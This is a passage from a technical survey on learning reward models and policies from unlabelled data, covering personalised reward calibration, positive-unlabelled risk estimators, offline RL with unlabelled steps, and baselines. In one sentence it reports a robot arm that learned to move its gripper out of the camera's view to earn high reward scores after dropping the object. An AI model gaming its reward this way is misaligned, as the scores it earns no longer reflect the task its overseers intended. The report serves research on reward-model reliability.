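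Other reward models have this problem to some degree. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, and found that the same score could correspond to different ranks among the 100, depending on the prompt. *WildReward* (2026) reports that conventional reward models are often poor at ranking responses across queries, and that a model trained on users' positive and negative reactions does better.

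### Centring pairs and calibrating scores

Xu and colleagues add a penalty on the average of the two scores in each labelled pair:

((winner's score + loser's score) / 2)²

This pulls each pair's average score towards zero without directly changing the difference between the two scores. In the example, exact centring turns both pairs into (0.5, −0.5), and a threshold of zero labels all four responses correctly. In practice the penalty has a weight of only 0.01, so it encourages centring rather than enforcing it. Prompts in the pool have no pairs to centre, so the model has to generalise from the labelled prompts.

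They also prove a bound that connects the two kinds of ranking. If m is the average score of a pair, then

loss across prompts ≤ loss within prompts + ¼ · Var(m)

The loss across prompts is the Bradley–Terry loss for a winner and a loser drawn independently, usually from different prompts. Swapping the two pairs reverses the sign of the difference between their averages, so the first-order effects cancel and only a squared term remains. In the example, the loss within prompts is 0.31 and the loss across prompts is 24.9, nearly all of it from the one wrong match. The averages, 100.5 and 0.5, have a variance of 2,500, so the bound is about 625, which is very loose. Centring the pairs reduces both the bound and the loss across prompts to 0.31.

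The method then turns scores into probabilities, separately for each user. It fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, and that estimates how likely a response with a given score is to be one the user preferred. For example, in three comparisons by one user, the winners scored −0.1, 0.6 and 1.2, and the losers scored −1.0, −0.4 and 0.3. In order of score, the outcomes are lose, lose, win, lose, win, win. The win at −0.1 and the loss at 0.3 are in the wrong order, so the curve averages them, which gives probabilities of 0, 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the method labels a response scoring 0.7 good and one scoring −0.6 bad, and abstains on one scoring 0.1.

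Each comparison contributes one winner and one loser, so the curve assumes that half of the responses are good. If 90% of the pool were good, a response halfway up the curve would have a 90% chance of being good, but the method would still leave it out.

The method then follows the usual pseudo-labelling loop, retraining the reward model from scratch in each round.

### What centring changed

Xu and colleagues tested each part on HelpSteer2 and Reddit TLDR. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of responses on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and they simulated users who weigh these qualities differently. Reddit TLDR contains real people's comparisons of summaries. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs the model ranked correctly for users whose comparisons were part of the main training.

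| Setting | Labels only | Labels and centring | Labels and pool | Labels, pool and centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, milder disagreement | 70.9 | 70.9 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| HelpSteer2, stronger disagreement | 65.4 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Reddit, 100 pairs per user | 69.5 | 69.4 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Reddit, 150 pairs per user | 69.0 | 69.1 | 62.5 | 70.9 |

Without centring, the pool reduced accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. With centring, it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points over centring alone. Centring alone made almost no difference, as expected, because the level of a pair's scores doesn't affect which response ranks higher.

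The version without centring still calibrated scores for each user and abstained on doubtful responses, but neither step prevented the harm. Abstention had little effect in general. On HelpSteer2 with stronger disagreement, accuracy varied by only 0.3 points across confidence thresholds from 0.5 (which effectively removes abstention) to 0.9.

It is less certain that centring works by making the pseudo-labels more accurate. In a separate test that used only the labelled comparisons, centring made the most confident tenth of the candidate labels 2.2 percentage points more accurate on HelpSteer2. On Reddit, a similar measure fell by 1.2 points, with an interval of ±3.7 points.

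New users gained less from the pool. For them, the method keeps the shared part of the model fixed and learns only a few personal weights from a small set of comparisons. Adding the pool to the centred model changed their accuracy by 0.0 to 0.6 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in only one of the four settings.

Xu and colleagues report that their method had the highest average accuracy in every main setting, on four benchmarks and against seven baselines. On Chatbot Arena, which contains real users' judgements of chatbot responses, it scored 82.0% overall, compared with 79.8% for the best baseline, LoRe. On Reddit with 100 pairs per user, it scored 70.4%, compared with 69.9% for MRM, another method for personalised rewards.

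The pool accounts for only part of these margins. LoRe, which uses the same form of reward model, scored 65.3% on Reddit for users in the main training. Xu and colleagues' model scored 69.5% with the labels alone and 70.7% with the pool and centring added, so more than three-quarters of its lead over LoRe was present with the labels alone. All of these models also start from the internal representation of a large reward model already trained on many other people's preferences. That model scored 78.6% before any training on Chatbot Arena users.

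They did not compare their method with SSPO or SSRM, arguing that neither can represent individual users. Testing a version of SSPO with centred pairs would show whether score levels were limiting SSPO on UltraFeedback.

### A pool from different language models

A pool of responses may come from different language models than the labelled comparisons. To test the effect of this, Xu and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, and varied how much of the pool came from two language models absent from the labelled data. They flipped 20% of the labels because accuracy with correct labels was already close to its maximum.

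| Share of the pool from the two new models | Gain over the same method without the pool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.21 | 2.58 to 3.82 |
| 25% | 3.07 | 2.31 to 3.73 |
| 50% | 2.14 | 1.32 to 2.90 |
| 75% | 1.22 | 0.57 to 1.84 |
| 100% | 0.66 | 0.10 to 1.18 |

The pool helped on average in every case, but the gain shrank by about four-fifths when all the responses came from the new models. For new users, accuracy with this pool was slightly lower than with no pool (82.45% against 82.66%). The shift was fairly mild, because all eight models were capable chatbots from about the same period. The two new ones were GPT-4 Turbo and Command R+, and the six familiar ones included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Xu and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to the models they tested.

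They also compared their method with MRM on HelpSteer2 while flipping up to half the labels. Their method's lead was largest, at 6.7 points, when half the labels were wrong. As in SSPO's word task, such labels give no information about what users want, so the lead must reflect how the two methods treat useless labels rather than what they learn about preferences.

### Better than the rival or good enough to copy

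Centring the scores within each prompt makes "good" mean better than a typical response to that prompt, which is not always good enough to copy. Suppose an assessor scores two responses to one prompt 9 and 7, and two responses to another prompt 3 and 1. Centring turns both pairs into (1, −1), so the response that scored 3 counts as good and the one that scored 7 counts as bad.

The difference can affect training. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar gaps between winner and loser but different quality. Models trained on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better overall than models trained on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less. A single threshold on uncentred scores could preserve such differences in quality only if the scores were comparable across prompts, which comparisons within a prompt do not ensure.

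Other kinds of feedback can determine the level without assuming it is the same for every prompt. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds the option of rejecting all the responses. The reward is then the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting them all, so a positive reward means the response is acceptable. With that option, the assessor would probably reject both the 3 and the 1.

People could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that these comparisons can be more reliable, because the two responses tend to differ more in quality, so the judge is less likely to get the order wrong. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) adds the condition that people must judge responses to every prompt on the same scale. A shared scale is plausible for two wordings of the same question, but it is less clear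 what it means for a correct date to be better than a good poem.

### When users disagree

Even when scores are comparable, a response may have no single correct class. Suppose 70% of users prefer a detailed answer and 30% a short one. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons gives the detailed answer a 70% chance of winning, which accurately describes the users as a group. If the learner labels the detailed answer as winning and the short one as losing, the labels are wrong for 30% of users. Retraining on them pushes the 70% towards 100%, and the minority's preference disappears from the model. A strict confidence threshold would leave this pair out, but SSPO has no such threshold and would have to put each answer in one class.

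Xu and colleagues avoid this by scoring every response separately for each user. The reward model learns a few shared scoring rules, two to five in the main experiments, and each user has their own mixture of them. The same detailed answer can then be a good example for one user and a bad one for another.

In their simulations on HelpSteer2, the accuracy of a reward model shared by all users fell from 63.0% to 53.1%, close to guessing, when disagreement between users went from milder to stronger. The personalised method fell from 71.6% to 66.0%. Disagreement does not explain all of the shared model's failure, because the large reward model it was built on scored 62.3% with no further training. Real users seem to differ less, or at least in ways that affect these tests less. On Chatbot Arena, the shared model scored 80.3% and the personalised one 83.0%.

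The unlabelled pool was no more useful when users disagreed more. It added 0.7 points on HelpSteer2 with milder disagreement and 0.5 with stronger disagreement. Most of the benefit came from giving users their own scores, which the labelled comparisons made possible.

Disagreement between users also means that the cluster assumption can hold for some of them and fail for others on the same pool. The pool has one distribution of responses, but each user may have a different boundary between good and bad. If detailed and short answers form two groups, the gap between them separates good from bad both for users who like detail and for users who dislike it, with the labels reversed. But for a user who cares only about accuracy, the boundary may run through the middle of both groups, in which case the gap is misleading.

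A single person's judgements can conflict in a similar way. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider comparisons between two images, where one may be more attractive and the other closer to the description. Labelling one image the winner and the other the loser does not record this trade-off, and the researchers show that the resulting labels can give a model conflicting training signals.

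Even with separate scores, the method needs labels, because the calibration curve requires some comparisons from every user. In the main experiments, new users supplied between 9 and 50. If the model is less certain about the responses that matter most to users with unusual tastes, abstaining could also leave those responses out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, or the number of responses that receive one, differs between groups of users.

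## Learning from a mixed pool without assuming two groups

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the expert trajectories as a sample of good behaviour and the pool as a mixture of good and bad behaviour. The good and bad drives can overlap, so the learner does not need a gap between them. In this literature π is the good share rather than a policy, and the density of the pool at features x is

p_pool(x) = π · p_good(x) + (1 − π) · p_bad(x)

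Castelli and Cover's learner starts from the same mixture but has to separate the two parts by their shapes. Here the expert trajectories show what p_good looks like, so the learner can subtract π · p_good from the pool, which leaves the bad part.

### Measuring errors on bad drives without labels

Suppose 30% of the pool is good, and a classifier accepts 90% of the expert's drives and 40% of the pool. If the good drives in the pool resemble the expert's, the classifier accepts 90% of them too, which is 27% of the pool. The other 13% it accepts must be bad. It also rejects good drives that make up 3% of the pool, so the learner can calculate a total error of 16% without any drives labelled bad.

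The same subtraction works for any loss. Let ℓ(x, good) be the loss on a drive whose correct label is "good", and ℓ(x, bad) the loss if the correct label is "bad". The average loss on bad drives, weighted by their share, equals the loss from calling the whole pool bad minus the part that comes from good drives. This gives the corrected risk:

π · E_expert[ℓ(x, good)] + E_pool[ℓ(x, bad)] − π · E_expert[ℓ(x, bad)]

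A large pool can replace a fair number of labelled bad drives. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite an earlier result that the corrected risk has a tighter error bound than ordinary supervised learning when

π/√n_expert + 1/√n_pool < (1 − π)/√n_bad

With 20 expert drives, 2,000 unlabelled ones and π = 0.3, this holds as long as the supervised learner has no more than 61 labelled bad drives. With π = 0.7, it holds only if the learner has no more than two. The result compares upper bounds for fairly simple classifiers, so it is a rough guide to actual performance.

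### Why the estimate can become negative

A flexible classifier can memorise the expert's recordings, accept those and reject everything else. In the example, it accepts 100% of the expert's drives and none of the pool. The formula then estimates that the bad drives it accepts make up 0 − 30% = −30% of the pool, and that its total error is also −30%. That looks better than a perfect classifier's error of zero, but the memorising classifier actually gets 30% of the pool wrong because it rejects every good drive.

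Kiryo and colleagues therefore do not let the estimated loss on bad drives fall below zero:

π · E_expert[ℓ(x, good)] + max(0, E_pool[ℓ(x, bad)] − π · E_expert[ℓ(x, bad)])

This removes the bonus for memorising, though a classifier that memorises can still score zero, the same as a perfect one. When the second term falls below a set limit on a small batch of data, their training program also takes a step that pushes the term back up.

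*Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization* (2022) reports a severe example of the problem on handwritten digits, where one version without the limit had an estimated training error of −0.47 and a test error of 0.49. Memorising would produce almost exactly these errors if 49% of the digits were positive, as in Kiryo and colleagues' version of the task. With the limit, the errors were 0.00 and 0.04.

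### What replaces the cluster assumption

The method instead assumes that the expert trajectories represent all the good behaviour in the pool, in the right proportions, and that the learner knows π or can estimate it.

Ben-David and colleagues' first example shows the advantage. The best threshold between its two bell curves is where the pool is densest. With enough data and π = 0.5, minimizing the corrected risk puts the threshold there and reaches the lowest possible error, 15.9%.

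A moderately wrong π does little damage in this example. The error is 16.7% if the learner assumes a share of 0.4 and 16.2% if it assumes 0.6. At 0.3 the error rises to 22.9%, and at 0.25 or less the learner rejects every drive. This happens whenever the assumed share is less than half the true one, because accepting a good drive then adds more to the estimated loss than rejecting it.

Kiryo and colleagues also found that guessing the share too low was worse than guessing it too high. They tested guesses between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true share. On photographs, 1.2 times worked best, probably because a larger assumed share (π) moves the method further from the version that memorises. So, as with SSPO, the setting that works best is not a reliable estimate of how much of the pool is good.

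The learner can sometimes work out π from the data. If some kind of drive is always good, the ratio of the pool's density to the expert's is exactly π for that kind of drive and at least π everywhere else, so the learner can use the lowest ratio as its estimate. If no kind of drive is always good, this estimate is too high, though perhaps only slightly. In Ben-David and colleagues' second example, it is 0.517 instead of 0.5. But with only a few demonstrations, the learner can't measure the ratio accurately. MESSI's results also depended on the share of good demonstrations, but its user did not have to supply it.

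The assumption about the expert is harder to repair. Suppose she demonstrates only motorway driving, while half of the good drives in the pool are in town. Nothing in her recordings resembles the town drives, so the correction leaves all of them in the bad part, and adding more unlabelled town drives will not help.

### Calling the whole pool bad

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary classifier to tell the expert's recordings from the pool, as if the whole pool were bad. If the two sets have equal weight and the classifier minimises the usual logistic loss, its ideal output is

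d(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_pool(x)) = q(x) / (q(x) + π)

where q(x) is the probability that a drive in the pool with features x is good. Where only good behaviour occurs, q = 1 and the output is 1/(1 + π), which is 0.67 when half of the pool is good. Where q is 0.5, the output is 0.5, and where q is zero, so is the output.

The output always rises with q, so with unlimited data the wrong labels don't change the ranking of drives. A learner that needs only a ranking could use this classifier without knowing π. With only a few demonstrations, though, the classifier can fit its training data better by memorising it. It then gives 1 to the expert's recordings and 0 to everything in the pool, so it no longer ranks the pool's good drives above the others.

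*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* tested this in adversarial imitation learning, where the unlabelled data are the robot's own attempts. A simulated robot arm had to learn to lift an object using 50 expert trajectories. The ordinary classifier kept recognising the trajectories it had trained on, but became worse at recognising others from the same expert. The corrected classifier recognised both throughout. The policy trained with it lifted the object nearly as well as the expert. On a harder stacking task with 200 trajectories, the corrected method did much better than the ordinary one but did not match the expert.

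The choice of π mattered here too. The classifier labelled everything a failure when π was low and everything a success when it was high, and 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. The true share of successes must rise as the robot improves, but the researchers kept π fixed and left a better treatment to later work.

They also used the method to find where a reward model was unreliable. The positive examples were states with known rewards, and the robot's own experience was the pool. The learner set the predicted reward to zero for any new state that did not resemble the positive examples. Without this check, the lifting robot learned to move its gripper out of the camera's view, where the reward model gave high scores even after the robot had dropped the object.

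### Weighting the actions to copy

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) used the corrected risk, with π set to 0.5 throughout, to learn a reward from fixed recordings, and then trained a policy on that reward. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, by Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022, a different team from the one that developed PerSPL), does not learn a reward. Its method, DWBC, copies recorded actions directly but gives more weight to those that a classifier scores as expert-like.

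The classifier also receives the probability that the current policy assigns to each recorded action. This is useful if the demonstrations cover only the last part of a route and the pool covers the first part, because even the good actions in the pool then occur in states that look nothing like those in the demonstrations. But it creates a feedback loop like the one in pseudo-labelling, since the policy influences the weights it then trains on.

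If the classifier's output is d, an action in the pool has weight 1/(1 − d). DWBC keeps d between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights run from 1.1 to 10, and even an action that the classifier rejects has at least a ninth of the highest weight. If less than 10% of the actions in the pool are good, the bad ones have most of the pool's total weight even with a perfect classifier. The expert's actions have weight α − π/(d(1 − d)), which the user can increase by choosing a larger α.

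Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on simulated walking robots and a simulated hand. In two of the three settings, they mixed part of a small set of expert trajectories into 1,000 poor ones and used the remaining expert trajectories as demonstrations. In the third, they took recordings of varied quality and used some of the best 5% as demonstrations. The table shows average scores over the 12 tasks in each setting, where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert.

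| Pool | Copy the demonstrations only | Copy the pool | Learn a reward, then a policy | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking: expert and random | 48.4 | 10.1 | 27.3 | 69.4 |
| Walking: varied quality | 46.1 | 42.9 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
| Hand: expert and poor | 43.9 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 52.8 |

DWBC scored higher than copying the demonstrations alone in 33 of the 36 tasks. It scored highest or tied for highest in 26 tasks (27 according to the paper's text). Its largest loss was on opening a door, where it scored 5.2 compared with the baseline's 31.0, but the baseline's standard deviation across five runs was 26.9.

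The advantage is clearest in the first and third rows, where the experiment satisfies the method's main assumption by design because the good trajectories in the pool come from the same source as the demonstrations. With varied quality, where good behaviour may differ from the demonstrations, learning a reward did about as well but took nearly nine hours to train, compared with under two for DWBC.

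Later work addresses two weaknesses of this approach. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) points out that the classifier's boundary tends to become biased when the pool is far larger than the set of demonstrations, and adds a term to the classifier's training objective to correct this. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) extends the non-negative risk to data with classes of very unequal size and to good examples that are hard to tell from bad ones.

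The other weakness is that weights like DWBC's measure how closely an action resembles the expert's rather than how good it is. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) notes that such weights discard useful actions in states the expert never visited. It instead trains the classifier to weight actions by their estimated advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would usually do in the same state.

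### Learning how the world responds

An unlabelled recording can be useful even if nobody knows whether the behaviour was good. For example, a reckless driver's recordings show how long a car takes to stop on a wet road. This evidence about the dynamics, or how the world responds to actions, is just as valid as evidence from an expert's drive.

*The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses decision problems with a linear structure and concludes that unlabelled data provide information about the dynamics but cannot reduce uncertainty about the reward. This is consistent with positive-unlabelled learning, which can learn about the reward from the pool only because it adds an assumption linking the pool to good behaviour.

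In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) have labelled recordings that include a numerical reward for every step. They give every step in the unlabelled pool a reward of zero, the lowest possible value, and train a policy on both sets together.

Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. A labelled recording goes from a junction to the exit in two steps, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the junction is worth 0.9. An unlabelled recording goes from the entrance to the junction in one step and then leaves the route. Zero is the correct reward for that first step, so combining the recordings gives the entrance a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although neither covers the whole route.

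Giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero is wrong when some of them reach the exit. If one in ten recordings of such a step is labelled with its true reward of 1 and the rest are given zero, the average reward in the data is 0.1. The best policy stays the same if the labelled fraction is the same for every action, because all rewards shrink by the same factor, but the ranking of actions can change if the fraction varies. For example, an action worth 1 that is labelled in 10% of its recordings appears to be worth 0.1, while an action worth 0.5 that is labelled in half of its recordings appears to be worth 0.25.

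A larger pool also reduces sampling error. In Yu and colleagues' bound, sampling error grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the error from wrong rewards grows linearly with it. With γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100, so accepting some wrong rewards to get more data makes most sense in long tasks.

### When zero reward helps and when it harms

One test used 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones for a hopping robot. The table gives average scores over ten runs. The reweighted version keeps only the steps in the pool whose cautiously estimated value is high compared with that of the labelled steps.

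| Labelled data | Pool | Labels only | Zero reward | Zero reward, reweighted | True rewards for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
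| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The method lowered the score in two rows, for different reasons. With medium labelled data and a random pool, true rewards would have raised the score to 38.9, so the zero rewards caused the drop. With expert labelled data and a medium pool, even true rewards gave only 64.6, so the problem was the pool itself. Reweighting the pool avoided that loss.

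The most surprising result is in the last row, where labelled data from random behaviour and an expert pool with no rewards led to a score of 95.9. Information about dynamics is unlikely to explain all of this. Algorithms that learn from fixed recordings usually stay close to the recorded behaviour because they can't test other behaviour. If most of the recorded behaviour is expert, the policy will partly copy it even with a reward of zero, so the method doesn't need to identify a good pool to benefit from it.

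The maze tasks are closer to the example of joining two routes. When the labelled data came from an expert, giving the pool zero reward raised a four-legged robot's score from 17.2 to 82.7 in a medium maze and from 0.7 to 33.1 in a large one. Three methods that learned rewards or values from the labelled data scored zero in both mazes, including two that treated the pool as negative examples. On a door-closing task, however, using a learned reward predictor led to success 99.3% of the time, compared with only 12.3% for zero reward.

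### A lower bound instead of zero

Zero may be far too low for a good action, while a predicted reward may be far too high in unfamiliar situations, which the policy will then seek out. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, choose a value in between. They predict the reward and subtract a margin for uncertainty, so that the result is probably below the true reward. Their method has four steps:

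1. Fit a flexible model, in their case a random forest, to the labelled rewards.
2. Fit a linear model to the errors that the forest makes on the labelled data.
3. Fit another linear model to the forest's predictions on the pool.
4. Add the two linear models together and subtract a multiple of the standard error.

The pool makes the margin smaller. Suppose the learner is estimating only the average score of a drive, from 100 labelled scores with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is then 0.20. If the forest explains three-quarters of the variance, its errors have a standard deviation of 1, and with 10,000 unlabelled drives the combined standard error is 0.10. For an estimate of 7, the lower bound at 1.96 standard errors rises from 6.61 to 6.80.

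This does not contradict the finding that unlabelled data cannot reduce uncertainty about the reward, because that finding assumes that the reward is linear in known features, which leaves nothing for the forest to add. Zhu and colleagues' pool helps when the linear model misses a pattern that the forest can detect. They fit the forest and measure its errors on the same labelled data, which may make the errors look too small and the lower bound too high.

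### What the recordings must cover

The method is "semi-pessimistic" because it uses cautious estimates of rewards but not of dynamics. Its coverage condition therefore requires the labelled data to include everything the best policy would do, and the labelled data and the pool together to include everything any policy might do.

An expert's demonstrations may satisfy the first part if they are varied enough. A pool of random exploration meets the second part much better than a pool of ordinary driving, which rarely shows what happens when a car turns into oncoming traffic. Zhu and colleagues propose an extension that is also cautious about dynamics and needs the recordings to cover only the best policy. In their simulations, the extension did better than the original when the pool came from nearly optimal behaviour, but worse when the pool was close to random.

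They prove that with an unlimited pool, the remaining loss depends on the error in the estimated reward on the labelled data. The pool can remove uncertainty about the dynamics, but the labels still limit what the learner knows about the goal.

Their main application is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, where an implant records brain signals every second but a measure of slow movement is available only every two minutes. They built a simulator from one patient's data and generated 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations for each run. The table shows the average total reward over 200 runs, and values closer to zero are better.

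| How the method uses the pool | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Not at all | −1,198 |
| Not at all, but with cautious rewards | −1,179 |
| Lowest reward | −1,205 |
| Predicted reward | −1,166 |
| Cautious about rewards and about planning | −1,142 |
| Semi-pessimistic | −1,124 |

The semi-pessimistic method improved on the labelled-only baseline by about 6%, while the lowest-reward method did slightly worse than that baseline. In a separate artificial task, the lowest-reward method got worse as the pool grew. The semi-pessimistic method also had the best results in most tests on simulated walking robots.

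The brain-stimulation test favours the method in two ways. The simulator chose stimulation levels at random, which makes the coverage condition easy to satisfy, and it generated rewards from a random forest, the same kind of model the method uses to predict them. A pool recorded under a doctor's fixed settings would cover far fewer actions, and a patient's real response may be harder for a forest to predict.

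## Checking whether the unlabelled data help or harm

Unlabelled recordings alone cannot confirm any assumption that links them to good behaviour. Even clear groups may reflect the route, destination, driver or style rather than quality. A user therefore needs to find out what the groups mean, and then whether using the recordings led to a better policy.

### Groups that mark an aim

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, set out to find groups of this kind. They assume that the recordings come from people pursuing a few different rewards, and that nobody noted who was pursuing which. Their algorithm starts with random rewards and repeats two steps:

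1. For each trajectory, compute the probability that it belongs to each group. This is proportional to the group's share of the recordings times the probability of the recorded actions under the group's reward.
2. Refit each group's reward to the trajectories, weighted by these probabilities, and update the shares.

This is expectation–maximisation with several competing rewards, whereas the version that Audiffren and colleagues compared with MESSI had only one.

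Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested an algorithm on 12 trajectories across a 5 × 5 grid with puddles in the middle. Five came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm sorted the trajectories by aim and divided the probability of ambiguous routes between groups. The researchers had asked for five groups, and three were copies of the other two. The number of groups an algorithm returns is therefore weak evidence about the number of aims.

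In another test, a person drove along a simulated highway in four styles:

| Style | Other cars | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | avoids them | avoids it |
| Student | avoids them | does not mind |
| Demolition | hits every one | avoids it |
| Nasty | hits every one | does not mind |

All four styles can be equally skilful. A tight group of Demolition drives means that someone hits cars consistently, and a learner that mistook consistency for expertise would copy them. Users may also disagree about the boundary, since someone who cares only about collisions would put Safe and Student together.

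Groups can also reflect demonstration quality in this model, because smaller reward weights have the same effect as a lower reliability β. If two groups have weights in the same proportions but one group's weights are smaller, that group probably wants the same things and achieves them less reliably. If the proportions differ, the groups probably have different aims.

Grouping by aim is still useful when an expert provides only a short demonstration. The learner computes the probability that the demonstration belongs to each group, averages the groups' rewards in proportion to those probabilities and plans using the averaged reward. If the demonstration has an 80% chance of belonging to a group with a collision weight of −1 and a 20% chance of belonging to one with a weight of +1, the averaged weight is −0.6. On the highway, with a Student drive as the demonstration, this worked better than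 either learning from the demonstration alone or treating all the recordings as one expert's.

### How a larger pool can increase the error

A wrong assumption can do more harm as the pool of unlabelled data grows. Fabio Cozman and Ira Cohen explain why this happens with generative classifiers in a chapter of the textbook that Chapelle and colleagues edited. These classifiers model how each class produces its features, and they are fitted to labelled and unlabelled examples together.

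Their invented example predicts a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. Half of the babies are girls. Among mothers expecting girls, 80% have no craving, compared with 10% of those expecting boys. Weight gain depends only on the craving. Of the mothers without a craving, 70% gain less than 15 pounds, compared with 20% of those with one. The best rule ignores weight gain and predicts a girl if the mother had no craving and a boy otherwise, which is wrong for 15% of babies.

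Now suppose the learner wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are unrelated both among mothers of girls and among mothers of boys. It is given how often each group has cravings but has to estimate the rest. With plenty of labelled examples, it correctly estimates that 60% of mothers of girls and 25% of mothers of boys gain less than 15 pounds. The resulting classifier makes the same predictions as the best rule.

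In the unlabelled data, mothers who have no craving tend to gain less weight, and the learner's model can explain this association only through the baby's sex. The correct figures of 60% and 25% would account for about half of it (a covariance of 0.061 instead of 0.124). To account for all of it, the learner fits figures of 78% and 7%. The model then treats weight gain as strong evidence of sex and predicts a girl whenever the mother craved chocolate but gained little. The error rises from 15% to 22%.

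The same thing could happen with drives, because motorway traffic may make driving both faster and smoother, whoever is at the wheel. A model that attributes every association between features to the driver's skill would then treat speed as evidence of skill.

In general, if a share s of a very large data set has labels, maximum likelihood chooses the parameters θ that maximise

s · E[log p(x, y | θ)] + (1 − s) · E[log p(x | θ)]

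The first term measures how well the model explains features and labels together, and the second how well it explains features alone. If the model is correct, the same θ maximises both terms, and extra unlabelled data only make the estimate more precise. If the model is wrong, the two terms can have different maxima. Adding unlabelled data lowers s, which moves the solution towards the second term's maximum, and that may not give a good classifier.

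Unlabelled examples can still help when the model is wrong. In a second example, Cozman and Cohen use two features that have a correlation of 0.8 in one class, while the learner assumes they are independent. The error is 7.36% in the limit of many labelled examples and rises to 8.14% when unlabelled examples dominate. The best boundary of the same form has an error of 6.98%. But when the correlation is −0.8, the unlabelled examples move the boundary closer to the best one.

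Whether unlabelled data help also depends on the number of labels. With very few, the labelled-only estimate can be so imprecise that even a biased pool improves it. On the public Adult data set, unlabelled examples reduced the error when there were 30 labels but increased it when there were many more. A user who tests a pool with a small labelled set should therefore repeat the test after collecting more labels.

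### Labelling a random sample from each group

A user can check a pool in the following order:

1. Draw a random sample from each group in the pool and label it.
2. Train a labelled-only baseline with the same model and the same amount of tuning.
3. Vary the size of the pool and the weight of the unlabelled term.
4. Compare the two versions on held-out human judgements, and then compare the behaviour of the policies they produce.

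The sample in step 1 should be random because the drives nearest the centre of a group may be much more alike than the rest. The assessor also should not know which group a drive came from.

Suppose 18 of 20 sampled drives in a group are good. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval that works well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, it runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. Good drives are clearly the majority, although nearly a third of the group could still be bad.

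If only 11 of the 20 are good, the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.74, so even the majority label is uncertain. Giving the whole group one label would probably mislabel almost half of it. Unless a finer division separates the good drives from the bad, the grouping isn't informative about them.

A high share of good drives in one group is not enough either. If 18 of 20 drives are good in every group, most of the pool is good, but the groups do not help to find the bad drives. Copying the whole pool may then work about as well as a more elaborate method, as it did for UltraChat.

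The samples can also be used to estimate the share of good drives in the pool, which semi-supervised support vector machines and positive-unlabelled learning both need. If one group makes up 30% of the pool and 18 of the 20 drives sampled from it are good, while 3 of the 20 sampled from the rest are good, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.375.

For pseudo-labelled comparisons, the equivalent check is to have people judge a random sample of the pairs the filter accepted. Dividing the sample by topic or type of situation helps show whether the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair.

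### A fair baseline

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, showed how much an apparent gain can depend on the baseline. They implemented several image-classification methods on the same neural network, then gave each method, and the baseline trained without unlabelled images, 1,000 trials to find good settings.

An earlier paper on one of these methods reported that the unlabelled pool reduced the error on a standard set of photographs from 34.85% to 12.36%. With equal tuning, the pool reduced it only from 20.26% to 16.37%. The gain shrank from about 22 points to about 4, largely because the baseline was so much better. The best method reached an error of 13.13%.

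Other ways of using the same 4,000 labels worked about as well. A network first trained on a different labelled collection of images had an error of 12.09%, lower than any method that used the pool. The error was 12.91% after Oliver and colleagues removed from that collection the classes that resembled those in the test. A larger network with carefully chosen settings reached 13.4% without the pool or earlier training. Comparing this network directly with methods that used a smaller one would be unfair, but its result shows that changing the model can matter as much as adding a pool.

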